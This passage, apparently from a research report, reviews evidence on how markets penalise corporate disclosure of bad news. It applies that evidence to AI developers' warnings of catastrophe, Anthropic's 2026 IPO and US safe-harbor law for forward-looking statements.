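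Rees and Twedt reached the opposite conclusion from a much larger sample: 8,635 quarterly forecasts that 2,751 companies issued between 1993 and 2006. They paired each with a company that issued no forecast that quarter, was in the same industry, had a market value within 25% of the forecaster's and had earnings news within five cents a share. Among companies with bad news, those that gave guidance did worse over the quarter, and by more when the shortfall was larger:

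| Shortfall in earnings per share | How much lower the median return was for companies that gave guidance |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 cents | 4.1 percentage points |
| 6 to 15 cents | 7.9 percentage points |
| More than 15 cents | 8.6 percentage points |

With further controls, downward guidance was associated with a return about 9.3 percentage points lower. Many managers lower expectations on purpose so that they can beat them later, and 53% of those in the sample who guided downward then reported results better than their own forecast. But beating the forecast added only about 2.4 points to the return, too little to offset the drop associated with the guidance.

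A Heckman correction like Tucker's reduced the penalty to 6.9 points. Rees and Twedt also followed returns for three more quarters while controlling for the earnings the companies later reported, and the penalty did not shrink. They concluded that the market's reaction was not rational.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both find a penalty over the short window after correcting for selection. They disagree about what happens later, but Rees and Twedt corrected for selection only in the first quarter. Their longer tests control for earnings over the following three quarters, but not for damage that would take more than a year to appear in the accounts, such as a failed research program. Some of what they count as a lasting penalty may reflect such damage.

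*Do investors overreact to earnings warnings?* (2007) is also evidence against a lasting penalty. Shares of companies that warned did not later do better than those of companies that did not, as they should have if investors had marked them down too far. The shares that fell further also performed worse in the long run. Bulkley and Herrerias found a recovery only after a year, when shares bought and held for six months earned an abnormal return of 4.6%.

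By contrast, Bulkley and Herrerias found that the shares of companies that had warned kept falling in the first three months. Tucker's gap may therefore have closed without any recovery by the companies that warned. As investors slowly absorbed the news, the silent companies' shares may have fallen just as far. If so, staying silent keeps a company's share price higher for only a few months.

The doctoral dissertation *Earnings warnings* confirms that self-selection among companies that warn exaggerates the apparent penalty, but finds that a penalty for bad-news warnings remains after correcting for this. It also finds that companies were more likely to warn when the estimated effect on their share price was more favorable. If so, the companies that stayed silent would have lost more by warning than the companies that warned, and average losses among those that warned would understate the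 penalty the silent companies feared.

Taken together, the studies support a penalty of several percent that lasts for weeks or months. The evidence that it lasts longer is weak.

### Why the way of telling matters

An experiment by Libby and Tan (1999), which Rees and Twedt describe, offers one explanation for the penalty. Analysts forecast the future earnings of a company with disappointing results. Some saw only the results, some saw a warning and the results together, and some saw the warning first and the results later. Those who saw both together were less pessimistic than those who saw no warning, perhaps because they gave the company credit for candor. Those who saw the warning first were the most pessimistic, perhaps because they counted the same bad news twice. Real warnings always come before the results, but the experiment measured forecasts rather than trades with real money.

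How prominently a company presents bad news also seems to matter. Files, Swanson and Tse studied press releases announcing restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Companies that gave the restatement less prominence saw a smaller fall in share price and were less likely to be sued for securities fraud, according to Insurance Journal (2009). Because every company in the study announced its restatement, the difference is close to a pure penalty for candor, unless companies mainly play down the restatements that matter least.

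More detailed warnings, by contrast, went with better returns in two studies. Bulkley and Herrerias compared warnings that included a new earnings forecast with warnings that said only that earnings would be below expectations. In the following three months, shares lost a further 2% after the numerical warnings and a further 9.6% after the vague ones, apparently because investors took longer to work out how bad the vague news was. Church and Donker (2010), in *Profit warnings*, studied 149 companies listed in Amsterdam between 2000 and 2002 and found that more detailed disclosure went with better returns among companies that had to warn repeatedly. That study covers only three years on one small exchange during a market slump, so its findings may not generalize.

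### What executives say about disclosure

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed others. Asked why they disclose voluntarily, 92.1% agreed that it promotes a reputation for transparent and accurate reporting. Their reasons for holding back were more varied:

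| Limiting voluntary disclosure helps to avoid | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a precedent that is hard to continue | 69.6% | 14.7% |
| Giving away secrets or harming the company's competitive position | 58.8% | 24.8% |
| Lawsuits if results don't match forecasts | 46.4% | 25.5% |
| Follow-up questions about unimportant items | 36.7% | 30.5% |
| Unwanted scrutiny by regulators | 20.3% | 56.7% |
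| Unwanted scrutiny by shareholders and bondholders | 16.8% | 54.8% |

The executives could not choose fear of a lower share price as an answer to this question, and the closest option, investor scrutiny, came last. But their other answers show how closely they watched the price. About 78% said they would give up some economic value to keep earnings smooth, and one complained that many investors "sell first and ask questions later." Some said they released bad news early to build credibility and avoid lawsuits, although Graham and colleagues found that poorly performing companies were more likely to delay it.

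Only 10.4% of the executives the researchers approached took part in the survey, and those who did may have been unusually proud of their own transparency. Graham and colleagues note that surveys measure beliefs, which may not match actions.

Many companies have stopped giving earnings guidance. In surveys by the National Investor Relations Institute, the share of members whose companies gave it dropped from 77% in 2003 to 51% in 2007. Companies' fear of setting a precedent is understandable, though. One executive compared regular disclosure to a treadmill that a company can't get off, because investors expect the same information next quarter whether the news is good or bad.

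The companies that stopped disclosing had usually been doing badly. Their shares fell by an average of 4.8% over the three days around the announcement, and weak results tended to follow, so investors were right to be suspicious. Analysts' forecasts then became less accurate and more varied. Stopping disclosure therefore carries a penalty that a company avoids if it never starts.

In *The Pros and Cons of Disclosing News in Distressed Organizations*, on The CLS Blue Sky Blog, Desai and Schaupp reported that companies issued forecasts more often as their finances worsened, until they were in distress. They then issued fewer as the trouble deepened. A manager who expects the company to fail, or expects to lose the job anyway, has little reputation left to protect. However, the absence of a forecast is only indirect evidence of hidden bad news, because a company close to failure may be unable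 to predict its earnings.

Companies may also be tempted to hold back bad news when they sell new shares. Swedroe (2016) summarized work by Boehme, Fotak and May, who found evidence that companies issuing stock let bad news accumulate, which keeps the share price temporarily higher, and that the risk of a crash rises when the news comes out.

### What happens to the manager

A fall in the share price hurts shareholders, but managers decide whether to disclose bad news, and they may care more about keeping their jobs. In *Do Career Concerns Affect the Delay of Bad News Disclosure?*, Baginski, Campbell and colleagues (2018) found that managers with more reason to worry about their careers delayed bad news for longer. In their hand-collected data on chief executives' severance terms, the delay disappeared where the promised payment was large enough.

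The severance pay has to be very large. University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news*, which described an earlier draft of the study, put it at about $8 million, or nine times a typical chief executive's yearly salary. Terry College of Business' *The softer side of severance pay* gives three to four times annual compensation. Compensation includes more than salary, so the two figures may be consistent. The study covered the S&P 1,500, which makes up about 90% of American stock market value, and the effect was stronger for younger executives, who have more of their careers ahead of them.

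Boards do not grant severance at random, though, and one that promises a generous payment may also be more patient with bad results or attract executives who were already more candid. Severance may also not make up for everything an executive loses when dismissed. *Does Ex Ante Severance Pay Affect the Timeliness of Bad News Disclosure?* found that severance did less to speed up the disclosure of bad news where managers stood to lose more from dismissal, financially or otherwise.

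Wang and colleagues studied what happened to chief executives after they warned of bad results, comparing 1,320 company-years with a warning to 8,969 without one, from 1996 to 2010. Chief executives who had warned received smaller bonuses and more stock options, and their total pay did not change. One interpretation is that boards saw a warning as a sign of trouble ahead, so they tied more of the executive's pay to the share price. Wang and colleagues couldn't fully establish that the warnings came before the option grants, because companies did not have to disclose when in the year they granted options.

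The evidence that chief executives lose their jobs for issuing warnings is weaker. Wang and colleagues found some sign that forced departures were more common after warnings. They found clearer evidence that executives who had warned were safer than those who had not if the shares had done well that year, but in more danger if the shares had done badly. Lee and colleagues (2012), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that chief executives whose forecasts were more accurate were less likely to lose their jobs. Boards may therefore tolerate bad news more readily than inaccurate forecasts.

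Mukherjee, Wang and Okur (2026) found in *Why Even the Best Managers Are Slow to Report Bad News* that even highly able managers report bad news slowly. In the version that emlyon business school republished, they suggest that investors and lenders tolerate the delay because such managers are hard to replace, and tolerate it more in companies whose culture shows strong integrity. An admired founder might therefore be able to keep quiet about bad news for longer than an ordinary chief executive.

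### Do risk factors move prices?

Earnings warnings are voluntary, but since 2005 the SEC has required companies to describe their main risks in the annual report. Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing greater risk listed more risk factors and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Investors appeared to take this information into account when they valued the shares. These findings contradict what many people suspect, which is that lawyers fill these passages with boilerplate that investors ignore.

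Kravet and Muslu (2013) found that when a company added risk language to its annual report from one year to the next, its share price became more volatile and trading volume rose around and after the filing, while analysts' revised forecasts spread further apart. They concluded that the added language made investors see more risk. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) found that more specific risk passages drew a stronger market reaction and helped analysts judge a company's underlying risk.

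Higher volatility doesn't necessarily mean a lower share price, but investors who see more risk generally demand a higher return, which raises the company's cost of capital. As with earnings warnings, it is hard to tell whether this is a market penalty for disclosure. A company that adds a paragraph about lawsuits has usually just been sued, and investors may be reacting to the lawsuits rather than the disclosure.

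### From earnings warnings to warnings about AI

A developer that announces a late model or weak sales is in much the same position as the companies in these studies. Customers and auditors will discover the problem within months, shareholders bear the loss, and an early announcement may reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Dayanandan's team found the largest falls during booms, and AI developers have been selling shares during one.

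Even a temporary penalty is expensive in those conditions. If the fall imagined earlier for OpenAI's funding round had been Rees and Twedt's 6.9% instead of 3%, the lasting loss to existing shareholders would have been roughly $1.5 billion instead of $600 million. The 6.9% is an average for listed companies that analysts judged on a few cents of quarterly earnings, so the figure for a private company whose value depends on profits many years away could be much larger or much smaller.

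A manager who hides an earnings shortfall will have to report it within weeks, and much of the candor in these studies probably comes from knowing that. An AI executive who privately expects a catastrophe faces no such deadline. Nobody can check the executive's estimate, so disclosing it can't earn the reputation for accuracy that Graham's executives valued so highly.

Researchers could not repeat the comparison with silent companies among AI developers either. Rees and Twedt could match thousands of companies on the size of their earnings news, but no similar figure exists for the danger of AI, and there are only six leading American developers.

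Security incidents and failed safety tests are a better match, because outsiders can check them. A developer that has to publish such a result still chooses how prominently to present it. If investors react as they did to restatements, the developer would lose less by putting a failed test deep in a long safety report than by opening with it.

Most statements about AI risk are vaguer than any of the warnings in these studies. If investors react slowly to vague bad news, as Bulkley and Herrerias found, a share price that barely moves in the two days after an executive's warning doesn't prove that the warning cost nothing.

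## How share prices respond to warnings about AI

Investors can learn several things from a single warning of harm. Suppose an AI developer announces that its next model could help criminals break into banks. Investors may value the company more highly because the model seems more capable than they had thought, but they may also expect lawsuits and new regulation that would reduce its value. Some may decide that the world has become more dangerous for everybody. If the share price barely moves, investors may have ignored the warning, or these effects may have canceled out.

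### Three effects on the price

Investors seem to welcome news of more capable AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares shares that are very sensitive to AI with shares that are not, around the dates when Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other developers released major models. The AI-sensitive shares earned more in general, and their lead was larger around the releases. A warning that convinces investors of a model's power could raise a developer's share price in the same way, although a release also gives the company a product to sell.

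The second effect is the money the developer may lose through accidents, lawsuits or regulation. Limited liability caps shareholders' loss at the value of their shares, so the share price reflects the chance of an accident that would bankrupt the company, but not how much damage it would do beyond that point. If a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But shareholders would lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss is $1 billion, or 1% of the company's value. Their expected loss would still be $1 billion if the accident did $10 trillion of damage.

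In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. These failures had already happened, though, whereas a warning concerns harm that may never occur.

The third effect is a hazard that every asset shares. If humanity has a chance *h* of going extinct each year, any investor has a chance *h* each year of not being there to collect. Consider an asset that pays *D* at the end of every year for as long as people exist, and an investor who wants a yearly return of *r*. The chance of reaching the payment in year *t* is (1 − *h*)^*t*, so the value of all the payments is:

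*V* = *D*(1 − *h*)/(1 + *r*) + *D*(1 − *h*)²/(1 + *r*)² + … = *D*(1 − *h*)/(*r* + *h*)

With *r* at 8%, the asset is worth 12.5*D* if there is no hazard and 0.99*D*/0.09, or 11*D*, if the hazard is 1% a year, which is 12% less. Over ten years, that hazard adds up to nearly 10%, close to the estimate that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted in September 2026.

The formula does not depend on who issued the asset. Shares in an AI developer, a railway and a brewery with the same expected payments would all fall 12%, so the developer's shares need not fall relative to the market. An abnormal return, which excludes the market's movement, would show none of this loss.

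The match is less exact when companies expect their profits at different times. Shareholders in a young AI developer are paying mostly for profits many years away, and they are less likely to live to see those than next year's. If the payments grow by 5% a year, the same hazard does much more damage:

| Yearly chance of extinction | Value of a constant payment | Value of a payment that grows 5% a year |
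|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5*D* | 33.3*D* |
| 0.1% | 12.3*D* (down 1%) | 32.2*D* (down 3%) |
| 1% | 11.0*D* (down 12%) | 24.4*D* (down 27%) |

A developer's shares could fall further than the market even if investors didn't blame the developer for the danger. The same would be true of any other fast-growing company.

An invented example combines the three effects. A warning adds 4% to a developer's value because the model sounds powerful, takes off 2% because investors expect lawsuits, and persuades investors that the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1 percentage points higher. If the developer's payments to shareholders are constant, the last effect lowers its share price, and every other share price, by about 1.3%. The developer's shares then rise by 0.7% while the market falls by 1.3%, so the abnormal return is +2%. A researcher who looked only at the abnormal return would conclude that investors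 liked the warning, and would miss that it lowered prices across the whole market.

### What markets reveal about fear of catastrophe

Since a shared hazard hardly shows in one company's shares, some economists have looked for it in interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

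*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

*ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later, or to die before they can spend the money, so lenders demand a higher rate in both cases. A higher risk of extinction raises *ρ*, while faster growth raises *g*. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30% a year, which some economists think advanced AI could bring, gives 31%.

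Chow and colleagues regard share prices as a much worse gauge. Advanced AI could make shareholders rich or make their shares worthless by killing everyone. Even if it goes well, governments might seize the profits, and faster growth would raise the interest rate at which investors discount them. They also pointed out in 2023 that the company that succeeds might not be publicly listed, though Anthropic's listing has weakened that objection.

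The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is a useful comparison. Chow and colleagues cite a study by Finer that found shares fell further in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba. Investors can evidently price in the risk of a catastrophe, provided it threatens some companies more than others.

In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that either investors did not expect AI to transform or end the world within that time, or the market was badly wrong.

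But low rates may not show that investors feel safe. Some people who fear extinction may keep saving because their savings matter only if the world survives. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing," so the effect on saving may depend on what kind of growth AI brings. High rates would be ambiguous too. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect automated labor to belong mainly to whoever is wealthy when the technology arrives. They compete for wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates substantially even without any fear of extinction.

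In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured how US Treasury yields changed from 15 trading days before to 15 trading days after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields should have risen if the new models had made investors more afraid of extinction or more hopeful of enormous growth, but they fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points. When the same calculation was repeated 5,000 times with random dates, changes that large occurred only 2% to 3% of the time for bonds of 10 years or longer. But over a window of five days either side of the releases, the change was not statistically significant.

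Andrews and Farboodi calculated that the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of "doom" or "bliss" by about 0.13 percentage points, or else lowered their expectations of ordinary growth. In their model, extinction and limitless abundance affect asset prices identically because money stops mattering in both, so prices can't show which outcome investors had in mind.

The fall in yields also does not appear across all AI releases. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the work with 47 models, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone could download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around a typical closed release and rose by about as much around a typical open one. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero. He found no meaningful difference between better and worse models, which is odd if investors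 were reacting to the technology's power.

Newspaper coverage measures talk about danger more directly. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025 and sorted their topics into seven kinds of risk. She then tested whether shares that were more sensitive to each kind of news earned higher returns, as they should if investors demand compensation for that risk. Only news about misinformation gave a reliable result. The shares most sensitive to it earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least sensitive, after standard adjustments.

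Shen found that most stories on the days when this news peaked were about policy, such as the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and voluntary safety commitments. She concludes that investors probably care whether AI policy is clear. She could not get a testable news series for failures in the safety of AI systems, the kind of risk closest to catastrophe.

In *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, Campos-Martins (2024) identified moments when the shares of large American AI companies became volatile together, then looked for the cause. She lists acquisitions, new products, new versions and regulation. None of these is a warning of harm, although a warning could move shares indirectly by making regulation more likely.

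These studies offer little evidence that share prices reflect fear of an AI catastrophe, though their methods are so indirect that they could easily miss it. They do suggest that investors react to AI policy, so a warning may affect a developer's share price more if it leads to a new law than if it only causes worry.

### Talk of danger as marketing

Critics of the AI industry have long suspected that its leaders warn of catastrophe to make their products sound powerful. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, both signed it. Popular Science ran the headline *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*.

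The suspicion is reasonable, since such a warning is easy to make and impossible to check. The warning may also encourage rules that a large developer can afford to follow and a small competitor can't, and it sets a company known for caution apart from its rivals.

AI companies haven't behaved as if they thought warnings about AI attracted investors. If warnings did, the intense public alarm of September 2026 should have made it an excellent time for OpenAI to list, but Altman called it a bad one. Anthropic could have emphasized the danger in its prospectus, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the prospectus played it down and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Lawyers may have insisted on that, but a company that thought talk of extinction attracted investors would presumably have included more of it.

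CIO Dive reported that when the Center for AI Safety published its 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, the group acknowledged how hard it was to raise severe risks while large companies' share prices were rising on announcements about AI. Companies were getting those rises by announcing that they would use AI, and did not need to mention extinction.

Warnings can also serve as marketing to people other than shareholders. They may help a developer recruit researchers who worry about AI, or get politicians to listen to it. Those benefits could eventually raise the share price, but too slowly for anyone to trace them to a particular speech. A warning may also be sincere even if it helps the company.

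### How an event study works, and why one event proves little

The usual way to test for such effects is an event study. Researchers first use several months of ordinary trading to estimate how a company's shares move with the market. This gives them two numbers, *a* and *b*, for predicting the share's return on any day from the market's return, *M*. They then subtract the prediction from the actual return, *R*:

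Abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *bM*)

If *a* is zero and *b* is 1.5, a 2% fall in the market predicts a 3% fall in the share. If the share actually falls by 5%, its abnormal return is −2%. Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over the few days around the event, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to absorb it.

Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the event. Suppose a developer's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3% a day. On about one ordinary day in twenty, the abnormal return would then be larger than 6%, up or down, so a 3% fall caused by a warning would not stand out. Averaging over many events reduces the noise in proportion to the square root of their number, so detecting an average effect of 1% would take about 36 similar, independent warnings. If five developers' shares react to the same speech, that is closer to one observation than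 five.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21% after AI incidents, based on five American companies. With a sample this small, one company could account for most of the average. If one lost 90% for an unrelated reason and the other four lost just under 4% each, the average would be the same.

The size of the measured loss also depends on which index the researcher uses for comparison. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news about the chipmaker Intel that raises the shares of its rival AMD. If a researcher measures Intel against an index of chipmakers that includes AMD, Intel's abnormal loss looks too big. If a developer's warning lowered the shares of all AI companies, an index of those companies would fall too, and the researcher would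 wrongly find little or no abnormal loss. Even an index of the whole market doesn't fully solve this, because Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet make up so much of it.

Nobody seems to have published an event study of AI developers' own safety warnings. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, leaves the link between incidents and stock returns to future research. Most warnings of harm have no clear date, which would complicate such a study. An executive may repeat the same fear in dozens of interviews, whereas an earnings warning comes out at a particular minute and contains a new number.

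Anthropic is the most interesting company to study, but also the hardest. By December 4, 2026, its shares had traded on only 11 days, too few to establish how they normally move, and it had issued most of its warnings before its shares were listed.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic published its prospectus, which included its warnings about AI, on October 26, 2026. On November 18 it priced its shares at $83, above the range it had led investors to expect, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The same day, signatories to a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

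Trading opened the next day at $111.50, 34% above the offering price. Before ringing the opening bell, Dario Amodei said that AI would turn out very differently if people were "obsessed with safety" than if they paid it little attention, Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports. According to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), the shares closed at $97.17, up 17% from the offering price, on a day when worries about the outlook for AI pushed the main American share indexes to seven-month lows.

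We can't tell from what happened whether investors minded the warnings, because we don't know what the shares would have sold for without them. If that price was $90, the warnings cost shareholders $7 a share at the $83 offering price, but if it was $75, the warnings added $8 a share.

The prospectus also contained much other news, including that Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, against $4.6 billion in all of 2025. A company growing that fast could sell its shares for more than expected even if its candor had lowered the price considerably. Most of the warnings were also old, so investors had probably already allowed for them.

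The first-day rise is even less informative than the offering price. Anthropic and its banks chose the $83, and companies commonly set an offering price somewhat below what they think the market will pay so that the shares sell. SpaceX's shares also jumped when it listed in June, though it has no comparable reputation for warning about its products. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 13% below their opening price and fell another 8.5% the next day, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026). Over the two days, they gained about 7% from the offering price but lost about 20% from the opening price.

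The small number of shares on sale may also have helped the price. The offering covered about 6% of the company, so it needed to attract only the most enthusiastic investors. Those who thought the company dangerous or overpriced could stay away. Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, Stan notes.

Outsiders wrote the statement from the Center for AI Safety, so any loss it caused would not be a penalty for Anthropic's own candor. The signatories mostly criticized conduct that was already public, and investors had less than a day to read the statement before trading began. The high opening price shows that the statement didn't deter enough buyers to make the offering fail, but it may still have had some effect.

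The sale does show that investors will fund a company that warns about its own technology, even if they penalize it for doing so. Anthropic (2026) reported that the public offering eventually raised $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

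News reports differ on how much Anthropic was worth. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued it at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it much lower. Dividing each valuation by the share price gives the number of shares behind it:

| Moment | Share price | Reported value | Implied number of shares |
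|---|---|---|---|
| Offering, November 18 (Scripps News) | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | 18.1 billion |
| Start of trading, November 19 (ABC News) | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion | 18.0 billion |
| Close, November 19 (ABC News) | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | 18.0 billion |
| Close, November 19 (Bhuiyan) | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | 13.4 billion |

The first three valuations differ only because the price moved. The last is based on about 4.6 billion fewer shares. It probably leaves out either shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as employees' stock awards, or one of the company's several classes of stock. The extra shares the banks bought and those sold privately total less than half a billion, too few to explain the gap.

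The amounts raised differ because they include different sales. Anthropic first sold 980 million shares for $81 billion. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. The private sale raised the total to $119.5 billion.

### Anthropic's backers and the September resignation

Before Anthropic listed, a researcher could look for an effect of warnings on the share prices of companies that had invested in it, such as Amazon and Alphabet. The obvious week to test is the one in September 2026 when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that AI developers were "gambling with our lives." The story spread well beyond the technology press, and Semafor mentions that the singer Sheryl Crow joined in.

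These backers are so large that a fall in Anthropic's value would have little effect on their share prices. Anthropic was worth $965 billion after its May funding round, and Alphabet was worth roughly $3.8 trillion just before its shares fell in October. If Alphabet owned a tenth of Anthropic, the stake would have made up about 2.5% of Alphabet's value. A 10% fall in Anthropic would then have lowered Alphabet's shares by only a quarter of a percent, which is less than they move on most days. Amazon's size creates the same problem. A large fall in either company's shares that week would need some other explanation, and confidence in Anthropic could have dropped seriously without either share price falling.

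The backers' investments are better evidence. Google and other companies bought Anthropic's shares in the $26 billion private sale, ten weeks after the resignation. Google had seen the same warnings as everyone else and paid the full offering price. However, it also sells computing power to AI developers, including Anthropic, so some of the money it invests may come back as revenue. An investor without that connection might have been less willing to overlook the warnings.

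### Warnings of shortfall

Investors' reactions to disappointing business news are easier to find than their reactions to warnings about AI. The largest was a 12.6% fall in Alphabet's share price in October 2026, after weak results and the news about AI Mode.

Anthropic also had disappointing results that month, with third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. At that rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year, but Mowshowitz writes that it "was not good growth" by Anthropic's standards, because the company had struggled against OpenAI and others. Anthropic had no listed shares yet, so he used prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to estimate that the news cut the company's value by about 4%. He thought the fall would have been larger if investors had not already known that Anthropic was having a difficult few months.

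That 4% is a rough estimate from thin markets, and it covers the whole effect of the news. The prospectus did not contain full results for the quarter. Some people accused Anthropic of hiding them, but Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too little time to prepare them to the standard a prospectus requires.

In August 2025 Altman gave a broader warning, telling reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. Technology shares fell the following week, and many news reports linked the fall both to his remark and to a report by MIT researchers, who had found that most companies' experiments with generative AI had not produced a measurable return. Because both stories circulated in the same few days, nobody can say how much of the fall was due to Altman. OpenAI had no listed shares, so most of the immediate losses fell on shareholders in other companies. An executive who cared only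 about OpenAI's funding might still have hesitated to give such a warning, since the same investors would be deciding whether to buy into its next round.

In each of these cases, investors learned something about revenue or about what other people would pay for AI shares, and they could change their forecasts the same day. Warnings of harm rarely contain anything investors can put into a forecast, which may be why no comparable fall has followed one. A developer that disclosed a specific danger with a measurable financial cost, such as a fault that would force it to withdraw its best-selling model for six months, would be warning of both harm and lost revenue. Investors would have good reason to treat it as they treated Alphabet.

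## Liability for forecasts and the limits of the safe harbor

Fear of lawsuits can lead executives to disclose risks that they would otherwise omit to protect the share price. Investors sue companies over forecasts that proved too optimistic and over dangers that the companies never mentioned. A lawyer may therefore advise a developer to say less about next year's sales and more about what could go wrong.

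Since 1995, US law has protected many corporate forecasts from investors' lawsuits. It does not protect forecasts made in a company's first sale of shares to the public, and it may not cover statements about catastrophic risk.

### How the safe harbor works

In the early 1990s, companies complained that investors sued whenever a forecast proved wrong and the shares fell. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a safe harbor, a rule that protects a statement from liability if the speaker meets certain conditions. Nearly identical versions appear in the two main securities statutes, as section 27A of the Securities Act of 1933 (U.S. Code, *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*) and section 21E of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 (U.S. Code, *§ 78u–5*).

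The safe harbor covers companies that already file regular reports with the SEC. It also covers officers, directors and employees who speak on such a company's behalf, outside reviewers whom the company hires, and underwriters (the banks that sell its shares) when they pass on its information. An investor who sues one of them over a forward-looking statement loses if any one of these is true:

- The speaker identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could lead to a different result.
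- The statement was immaterial.
- The investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. If the company made the statement, an executive officer who made or approved it must have known.

Suppose the chief executive of a listed developer tells analysts in January that the next model will go on sale in June, and it doesn't appear until December. Shareholders who bought in January sue. If the company had warned that a shortage of computing power could delay its models, and a shortage did, the safe harbor should protect it because of that warning. If its warnings were useless, the shareholders still have to prove that the chief executive knew in January that a June release was impossible. Under the ordinary fraud rule they could win by proving recklessness, but that isn't enough for a forecast.

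Because any one ground is sufficient, the safe harbor's text seems to protect even a forecast the speaker knew was false, if the warnings were good enough. Many judges have accepted that reading, though some have been uneasy about it. A judge can often dismiss the case before the shareholders' lawyers get to read the company's emails, so a private memo that contradicts the forecast may never come to light.

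Speakers on an earnings call don't have to recite every warning. They can say that results may differ and refer listeners to a written document, which can be any SEC filing. This is why Alphabet opened its second-quarter call by referring listeners to its risk factors. The safe harbor also doesn't require companies to update a forecast. A developer that learns in March that it can't meet a June target may be able to keep quiet, unless another rule requires it to speak.

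Congress did not define "meaningful," so judges have had to. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), the federal appeals court in Chicago considered forecasts by Baxter, a maker of medical products, whose warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed. Paul, Weiss, a law firm, explained that the court let shareholders examine internal documents to judge whether the warnings were adequate. They could not have done so if the warnings had named the risk that materialized. Some commentators expected companies to stop making forecasts as a result, but the law firm wrote about two years later that this had not happened. An AI developer that repeats last year's warnings after its models have learned to break into websites could face the same kind of challenge as Baxter.

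A launch date is clearly a forward-looking statement, because the definition includes plans for products. It also includes projections of revenue, earnings and spending, statements about future economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of these. An estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone doesn't obviously fit any of those categories. Nor does a promise that future models will stay under human control, unless a court treats it as a plan for a product or an assumption behind a forecast. The SEC could add categories by rule, but until it does, a developer that gives investors a probability of catastrophe, high or low, can't count on the safe harbor.

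### Where the protection stops

The safe harbor excludes statements that a company makes in connection with its initial public offering, so it did not protect anything in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus. The exclusion covers only the first offering. If Anthropic sells more shares in 2027, its forecasts in the prospectus for that sale can qualify.

The safe harbor doesn't cover private companies either, unless they already file regular reports for some other reason. Eligibility depends on the company's status when the speaker makes the statement. Sam Altman's remarks about OpenAI's plans are outside the safe harbor for now. Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown is also outside it, even though Anthropic listed two months later.

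The safe harbor also does not protect forecasts inside audited financial statements. For example, an AI developer has to estimate how many years its computer chips will remain useful. A longer estimate makes annual profits look higher because it spreads the chips' cost over more years.

The safe harbor also applies only to private lawsuits. The SEC can still bring a case over a forecast even when shareholders can't sue over it. If the SEC wins an order against a company for securities fraud, the company loses the safe harbor for three years for statements about its business.

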